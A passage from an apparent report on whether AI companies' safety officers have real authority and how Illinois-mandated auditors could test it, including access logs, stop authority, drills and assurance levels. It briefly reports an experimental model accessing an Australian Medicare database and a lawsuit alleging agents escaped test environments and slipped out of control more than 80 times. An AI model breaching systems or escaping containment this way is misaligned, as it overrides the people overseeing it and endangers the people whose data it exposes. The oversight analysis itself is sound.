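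Even if the firings were justified, they could discourage other staff from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but a cautious employee who heard about the case might well stop taking calls from outside auditors. Whistleblower laws may not protect her, because an ordinary technical conversation with a nonprofit may not count as a protected report.

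Korbak suggested clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A company could also give written reasons when it dismisses someone who works on safety, and have a board committee review the decision first. These steps would protect employees who followed the rules, and make it easier for the company to show that it had fired someone for another reason.

On October 8, the three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, urging OpenAI to keep working with outside experts and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations and promised to embed external assessors. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot with the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

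### The Australian Medicare breach

A safety officer may also need authority over whom the company tells about an incident, and when. Rai notes that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database in 2026. The breach involved a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not immediately tell the Australian government.

A delay can be innocent, because it takes time to establish what an agent did and which systems it touched, and OpenAI was reviewing many agent actions that summer and notifying the organisations it had affected. A company may also cause needless alarm if it sends out every unconfirmed suspicion. But the owner of a breached system needs to know early, since it may have to change passwords or check whether anyone has copied patients' records. A short warning with few details would be enough for that.

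To judge whether safety staff had any authority over the notification, an investigator would need to know when they learned of the breach, whether they asked to inform Australia, and who decided to wait. If the safety chief asked to send a warning on the first day and a lawyer held it back, she lacked a power she needed. If she heard about the breach only when the lawyer did, the problem was her access to information.

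US state rules might not have helped much, because even a report made under Illinois's 72-hour rule would have gone to the state and would not by itself have reached Canberra. A company could fix this by letting its safety officer notify the owner of an affected system without anyone else's approval.

### How complete is the public record?

The table applies the same questions to the main cases.

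| Case | Who raised it | Who decided | Did safety staff prevail? | Cost to the company | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment team's computing power, 2023–2024 | Leike and his team | OpenAI's leadership | Mostly not, by staff accounts | The team's two leaders left | Leike and unnamed staff |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI; no individual identified | Unclear | Two weeks of some training in August; September's cost is unclear | OpenAI and press reports |
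| Anthropic's paused training environments, 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic; no individual identified | Unclear | Several weeks of some training | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal testers | OpenAI; no individual identified | The result matched Jain's stated view | A planned October release | Jain and press reports |
| METR's access to OpenAI, summer 2026 | Korbak | OpenAI's leadership | Partly | Some disclosure of internal records | Korbak, OpenAI and unnamed staff |
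| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic, probably with its officer's support | Probably no dispute | None; the change avoids future delays | Anthropic and press reports |
| Notice to Australia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Press reports |

The publicly known cases are a biased sample. A researcher who resigns in protest can publish a statement immediately. An officer who persuades the product team to delay a release by a week has nothing to announce, and the company may prefer that customers never hear about the problem. An officer who loses the argument but stays in the job usually keeps quiet too.

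A public resignation doesn't show how often a safety officer got her way. Suppose an officer has 20 serious disagreements with product teams in a year. She wins 12, gives way in 7 and resigns over the last one. The public sees only the resignation and may conclude that she had no power, although she won most of the disagreements. An officer at another company who won only 2, gave way in 17 and resigned over the last would look the same to the public.

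Company announcements are biased in the other direction, because companies have a reason to publicise a pause that makes them look responsible and little reason to disclose that the chief executive rejected the safety chief's advice. Employment terms can also keep former staff quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

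Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, but it has also had intense press coverage since Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, and several of its researchers have argued in public. The cases therefore don't prove that OpenAI treats safety staff worse than its competitors do. A company where nobody complains may have an effective safety officer, or staff who are too frightened to talk. Finding out which is true requires seeing disagreements that never became public, so it is a task for an auditor with access to internal records.

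### Staff letters and lawsuits

A staff survey could reduce this bias by including people who never resigned. The closest thing to such a survey from 2026 is an open letter that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July, calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. The signatories chose themselves, and the number of signatures doesn't show what share of staff agreed. The letter was also about the pace of AI development, so it isn't evidence of whether a safety officer at any of these companies could stop a release.

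A useful survey would ask a random sample of staff whether they had seen someone raise a serious safety concern in the past year, what happened next, and whether they would raise one themselves. An outside body would have to run it and keep the answers anonymous, because staff who had watched colleagues hand over their phones might not trust a survey run by the company.

Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and its caption does not cite SB 53. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence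 that its safeguards were too weak.

Bonta claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. If safety staff missed the signs, the company needed better monitoring, but if someone noticed them and a manager decided to continue, the problem was a lack of authority to stop the test. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the company may have made dozens of decisions about whether to stop a test.

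The state makes these claims "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI developer has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards.

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the complaint, Bonta describes the response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

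Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses them of "suppressing internal safety warnings". It presents one side of a dispute, and the case concerns a consumer product more than catastrophic risk. Still, if Florida can identify the warnings, it should also be able to find out who wrote them and who rejected them.

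If either case gets that far, lawyers could question safety staff and executives under oath and compare their answers with emails from the time. Testimony has limits too, since witnesses forget things and protect themselves, and a settlement could keep much of it private. But a safety chief would have to say whether she ever asked the company to stop and how it responded, which press statements have so far left out.

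## How can an auditor tell whether the authority is real?

An auditor can check most of a safety officer's powers from records that the company creates anyway, such as access logs, budget requests and board papers. Stop authority is harder to check because an officer may go years without using it. The auditor then has to study smaller disputes, question staff in private or ask the company to run a drill.

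Auditors in Illinois will have to make this judgment from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, so there are no earlier reports to use as models.

### What does the Illinois audit involve?

A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A traditional accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.

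The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on site or forbidding notes and copies. These rules make sense for model designs, but an auditor who can't take notes on emails and minutes will struggle to reconstruct a decision that took three days.

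The Illinois access clause mentions materials but not people, so an auditor there has no express right to interview anyone. She should put a right to private interviews in her contract before she takes the job. The draft federal bill would give auditors access to staff.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and audits;
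- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- the detailed assessment of internal controls, including the designation and empowerment of senior personnel;
- the people involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest they have;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The item on methodology could be very useful to outsiders. If the auditor assessed empowerment by reading the framework and interviewing the officer once, readers should be able to see that.

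The Act doesn't define "internal controls", as DLA Piper notes, and it doesn't define "empowerment" either. It also doesn't specify what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor working in February 2028 might have only a month of practice under the new framework to examine.

### Who can read the findings?

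The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

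Embarrassment is not a listed reason for redaction. Alder, the hypothetical company whose officer could only email her objections, could hardly claim that her lack of power to delay a launch was a trade secret. It could more plausibly justify redacting the test result she objected to. Readers would then learn that the company had overruled her, but not how serious the danger was.

State officials have no express right to the full report either. They can ask for access, but the Act gives them the report "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to have one sometimes. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

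### Testing design and operation

Birch, the other hypothetical company, has a rule that only the chief executive can lift the safety officer's hold on a release, and only in writing. An auditor testing the rule's design effectiveness might find that it covers public releases but not internal use, or that the officer often hears about a release after it has happened. To test the rule's operating effectiveness, she checks what happened to holds over a period such as a year.

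Financial auditors in the United States already make both kinds of judgment. Their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets a standard on internal control called AS 2201. It requires an auditor who tests whether a control operates to also consider whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. This is close to a test of empowerment, and it applies to ordinary controls such as approving a payment.

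AS 2201 also ranks kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, reading the documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking is never enough by itself, so an auditor should not rely only on an officer's assurance that she could stop a release, however sincere.

The same standard requires auditors to evaluate a company's "control environment", which includes the attitudes of top management and whether the board understands and exercises its oversight role. At an AI company, this would include how the chief executive treats people who bring bad news.

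The comparison with financial controls has limits because those controls are used constantly. A company may approve 40,000 invoices in a year, so an auditor can learn a lot by sampling 40 of them. A safety officer may review only a dozen releases and hold none of them, which leaves the auditor with much less evidence.

Since January 2026, boards of companies that apply the UK's corporate governance code have had to declare whether their "material controls" were effective at the balance sheet date. Auditors only check whether the declaration is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit. They don't have to give an opinion on the controls themselves, according to Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*.

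Illinois law requires more of the auditor and less of the board. An AI company's directors could still voluntarily declare, for example, that their safety officer could have stopped any release that year, which would give the auditor a precise claim to test. The declaration should cover the whole year, because an officer who had full powers on December 31 might have lacked them when the company launched its main model in July.

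### What can auditors borrow from other standards?

The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* may be the closest thing in auditing to a definition of an empowered officer. It applies to how audit firms run themselves, not to their clients. It makes the firm's highest-ranking executive ultimately responsible for the quality system and requires the firm to assign people operational responsibility for the system as a whole, for ethics and independence, and for finding and fixing problems.

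These people must have the "experience, competence, authority, and time" their duties require, and should have a direct line to the top executive. The firm should hold its leaders accountable for quality through their performance reviews and pay. The top executive and the person who runs the quality system certify the yearly evaluation.

The paragraphs on these roles include no right to block an audit report and no protection from dismissal, but they do address time, which the six powers leave out. An officer who has every formal power but also runs a research division may approve a release because she had only an hour to read the file. An auditor can compare her calendar with the length of the files she approved.

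The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 and later postponed its effective date by a year, to December 15, 2026. In September, the PCAOB (2026) amended the standard to cut costs. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026), and the December date still stands (Prickett, 2026).

The original text required a firm to assign each of the three operational roles to one person. The amended version lets firms divide a role among several people or give it to outsiders. This may suit small firms, but it weakens the main benefit of designation, because several people can again blame each other.

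ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires top management to assign and communicate the responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles, and to make someone responsible for reporting on how well the management system performs. Companies can pay an outside body to certify that they meet the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate. A certificate is decent evidence that a company has assigned these roles, but the standard does not require that anyone be able to veto a release.

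### How to test each of the six powers

The auditor should start with designation, which is the easiest part to check. An appointment letter or board resolution should name the officer, list her duties and give the date she took over. The auditor compares this document with the framework in force on that date and notes any months when the post was empty.

She can then test each power:

1. Access to information. The auditor picks 15 serious test results from the testing system itself and uses the access logs to find out when the officer could first open the raw transcripts, and when she did. If a fifth of all serious results never reach the officer, a random sample of 15 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The sample must not come from the officer's own files, which contain only the results that reached her.

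2. A route to the board. The auditor lists every warning that the officer wrote for the directors and looks for it in the board papers and minutes, in her own words and with its original date. She can also ask a director what worried the safety officer most that year. A director who can't answer has probably not been hearing from her.

3. Stop authority. The auditor looks for every hold, refusal and request for delay, including informal ones in emails and chat messages, and finds out what happened next. She also checks whether the release software will publish a model without the officer's approval. If it will, a product manager in a hurry can get around her veto.

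4. Staff, budget and compute. The auditor compares what the officer asked for with what she got and when. A request for 10,000 chip-hours that the company grants in full a week after the launch counts as a refusal. It helps to compare product teams' requests over the same months, because everyone may be short of chips.

5. Independence from product targets. The auditor reads the officer's bonus criteria, share awards and performance reviews, and estimates what a delay would cost her. If she has a $200,000 bonus and 30% of it depends on launching this quarter, holding a release until the next one costs her $60,000.

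6. Protection from removal. The auditor checks who can dismiss the officer and on what grounds. She then looks at what happened to previous officers and to other staff who objected to a launch, including their ratings, promotions and departures. With only a few such people, she can't prove retaliation from the numbers, but she can ask the company to explain each case.

Private interviews help with all six. The auditor should choose the interviewees, including testers, product managers and former employees, and meet them without a manager or company lawyer present. Questions about events work better than questions about feelings. "When did someone last delay a launch, and what happened to them?" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you feel free to speak up?"

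Staff who remember OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may be afraid to talk to outsiders, so the company should confirm in writing that they are allowed to. The auditor should also be careful about promising anonymity, because the Illinois report must list the "personnel involved in the audit". This probably means her own team, whose conflicts of interest the report must also cover, but she should check this before the first interview.

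The anonymous reporting channel that Illinois requires also creates a useful record. Under the whistleblower section of the engrossed bill, a large developer must send each person who reports a danger a monthly update on the investigation. The auditor can check whether those updates exist and whether the problems they describe reached the safety officer.

### Tracing one release

An auditor who tests each power separately can miss how they fail together, so she should also follow at least one release from start to finish. She should start from a troubling test result and work forward, because if she works backward from the signed approval, she will mostly find documents that people wrote to support it.

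At Alder, the auditor would begin with the tester's alert on Tuesday. The access logs show that the officer never opened the transcripts, and the compute queue shows why nobody ran a second test. The emails and board minutes show who overruled the officer and when the directors found out.

Together, these documents show that Alder's officer lacked information, resources, stop authority and a route to the board during the same three days. None of them proves much alone, because an officer might have good reasons for not opening a transcript, and a full compute queue is normal before a launch.

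At Birch, the same search would turn up the officer's hold, the results of her second test and a written decision to lift or keep the hold. If the chief executive overrode her, the auditor would check that he followed the company's procedure for overrides. If he did, the override doesn't make her authority fake. But if he overrode every hold she placed, the auditor should report that her stop authority amounts to a right to be heard.

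### What if the officer has never objected?

An auditor cannot tell from the number of objections alone whether a safety officer has real authority. If she reviewed 12 releases last year and objected to none, the models may have been safe, or she may have approved whatever the company proposed.

If the reviews are independent and the officer objects with the same probability p each time, the chance of no objections in 12 reviews is (1 − p)^12. An officer who objects to 10% of releases on average has about a 28% chance of going a year without objecting. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 22%, because 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22. A year without objections is therefore consistent with any true objection rate from zero to about 22%, the one-sided 95% upper bound.

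More reviews would narrow the range slowly. Bringing the upper bound down to 5% would take 59 releases without an objection, which is nearly five years at 12 releases a year. The assumptions are also doubtful, because several releases may be versions of the same model, and an officer may grow bolder with experience or more cautious after a colleague loses her job.

The larger problem is that p measures how often she objects, whereas the auditor wants to know whether an objection would stop a release. Twelve reviews without an objection provide no data on that. Even if an officer objected three times and prevailed each time, the true rate at which the company complies with objections could, by the same method, be as low as about 37%.

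The auditor can get better evidence by having independent experts review the 12 files, without knowing the outcome, and mark any release that fell short of the framework's standard. The officer's silence looks reasonable if they find none, but bad if they find three, because an officer who objects to 80% of substandard releases would have less than a 1% chance of objecting to none of the three.

The auditor can also look for informal objections. An officer who gets a launch postponed by ten days in a casual conversation has used her authority without leaving a refusal on file. The auditor could find such cases by comparing planned launch dates with actual ones and asking the product managers why each date moved.

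To find out whether a company would obey the safety officer's objection, the auditor can examine smaller conflicts, such as the officer's attempts to stop a test, limit internal use or send a model back for more work. A company that overrules the officer on a two-day delay is unlikely to accept a two-month one. The company can also run a drill in which the officer puts a hold on a mock release and the auditor watches whether the software blocks the release and who tries to get around the hold. A drill tests the procedure well but reveals little about whether the chief executive would accept a real hold, because staff behave better when they know it is a drill and no drill can reproduce the pressure of a launch that competitors are about to beat.

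### How deep should the audit go?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that show how far readers can rely on an audit. The proposal covers companies as well as their models, including who is responsible for what and how the companies decide on releases. The lead author, former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, now works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

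| Level | Typical length | Evidence or method | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Achievable |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Decision records, escalation logs, compute records, interviews across safety, security, policy and product | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
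| 3, high | Several years | Ongoing oversight, with authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 audit would mostly establish whether a company has designated a safety officer and what powers she has on paper. A level 2 audit would examine whether she has used them, since auditors at that level compare how staff make decisions in practice with what the policy requires. The Illinois Act doesn't mention these levels, but a "detailed assessment" of empowerment seems to require at least level 2.

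Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want audits to stay current. Governance changes more slowly than software, so a thorough periodic review may be enough, with an extra one after a serious incident or a new release. A change in whom the safety officer reports to should also trigger a review. OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, so an audit finished that June would have been out of date by the end of July.

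### Has anyone reviewed governance at an AI company?

Outsiders have reviewed parts of safety officers' authority, but no published review seems to have tested that authority against internal records. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party assessments up to December 2025 concentrated on what models can do and covered risk governance and safety culture comparatively little.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which has been counted among the first level 1 audits, checked the company's risk assessment. This helps because an auditor who can judge whether a risk report is sound can also judge whether the safety officer should have approved it. But the review doesn't show what would have happened if the officer had refused.

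The most intensive outside review of an AI company's leadership was probably the one by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's board hired to examine its dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. Still, the inquiry suggests that outsiders with the board's support can reconstruct a disputed decision from internal records within a few months.

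### Can auditors judge without agreed criteria?

Auditors have no accepted practice for deciding whether an officer's authority is real. Two competent auditors could therefore examine Alder in 2028, reach opposite conclusions, and both claim to have followed the Act. One might find that its officer has no real authority, while the other might find her empowered because she can attend launch meetings and email the head of product.

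The problem is probably temporary. AS 2201, QC 1000 and the EU code overlap enough to support a common list, since together they cover authority, competence, time, resources and access to information. Company law also allows some vagueness. For example, the UK code doesn't define a material control, so each board has to draw up its own list.

Until a list of criteria exists, auditors should state their own and report on each power separately. "The officer can hold public releases but not internal use, and has never used that power" is more useful to an investor than "The officer is empowered," and a different auditor can check it the next year. The first few reports may set the standard for the rest, so a company with a weak officer should not supply the template.

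### Who pays the auditor?

Under the Illinois Act, the company picks and pays its auditor and can choose another one the next year. The Act bans financial ties and result-based fees, but it doesn't stop a company from dropping an auditor who criticised it. If an audit firm has four AI clients that pay the same fee, losing one over a harsh report would cut its income from AI audits by a quarter.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors are especially exposed because they have so few potential clients. They call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and AI companies. Brundage and colleagues also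 urge work on other ways to pay auditors. A state agency could, for instance, collect the fees and assign the auditors, though the Illinois Act gives no agency that job.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation. The history of QC 1000 suggests that audit firms may resist. The 2024 version required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to have an outsider evaluate their main judgments about their own quality systems. Firms complained that the idea had appeared suddenly, but board member George Botic pointed out that the regulator had been considering independent oversight since 2019, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB proposes rollbacks to quality control standard amid audit firm pushback*. The PCAOB dropped the requirement in the 2026 amendments.

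A paid auditor still has reason to do honest work, because her name is on the report, the methodology is public, and a later incident could expose a careless finding. These incentives are weaker than a regulator's power to withdraw her licence, but a paid audit is much better than letting the company assess itself.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Few organisations understand both frontier models and corporate control. Accounting firms know how to trace an approval through a company but may not recognise a misleading safety test. Specialist evaluators have the opposite problem, and many rely on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Demand is rising because the six companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors.

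The two kinds of firm can work together, since the competence clause in Illinois allows an auditor to contract with experts. An accounting firm could check the minutes, pay records and compute requests, while the specialists examine the tests behind a sample of releases. Much of the work on a safety officer is ordinary auditing. An auditor doesn't need to understand machine learning to see that her request for transcripts went unanswered for a week. But each firm may leave it to the other to judge the central question of whether the officer's decisions made sense given what she knew, so the lead auditor should judge this personally.

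Accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would help companies find good auditors, but a strict scheme could leave only two or three firms in the market. In the first few years, it may be better to accept less experienced auditors and have independent experts publish assessments of their work.

### Controls built for the auditor

A company that knows what evidence an auditor will check can produce it without making anyone safer. Alder could add a "safety consulted" box to its launch form and show that staff ticked it for every release. Its officer could file two minor objections a year, which the head of product would accept. These records would look better than those of a company where the officer and the engineers settle most problems in conversation.

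Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". They describe a similar weakness in financial auditing, where auditors who focus on procedure can miss problems that run through a whole company.

Auditors can make authority harder to fake by changing their samples every year, starting from raw test results, and asking what each objection changed. An objection that delayed nothing and led to no new test deserves little weight. Auditors should also avoid rewarding paperwork in itself. A verbal hold that stopped a launch, and that three people independently remember, is better evidence of authority than a perfectly completed form.

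A company might deliberately deceive an auditor, for example by holding the real launch meeting in a disappearing chat and staging another for the minutes. Audits at the first two assurance levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch this, and the public may still read a clean report as a guarantee. The lead auditor should therefore state which records she confirmed from a second source and which she took on trust.
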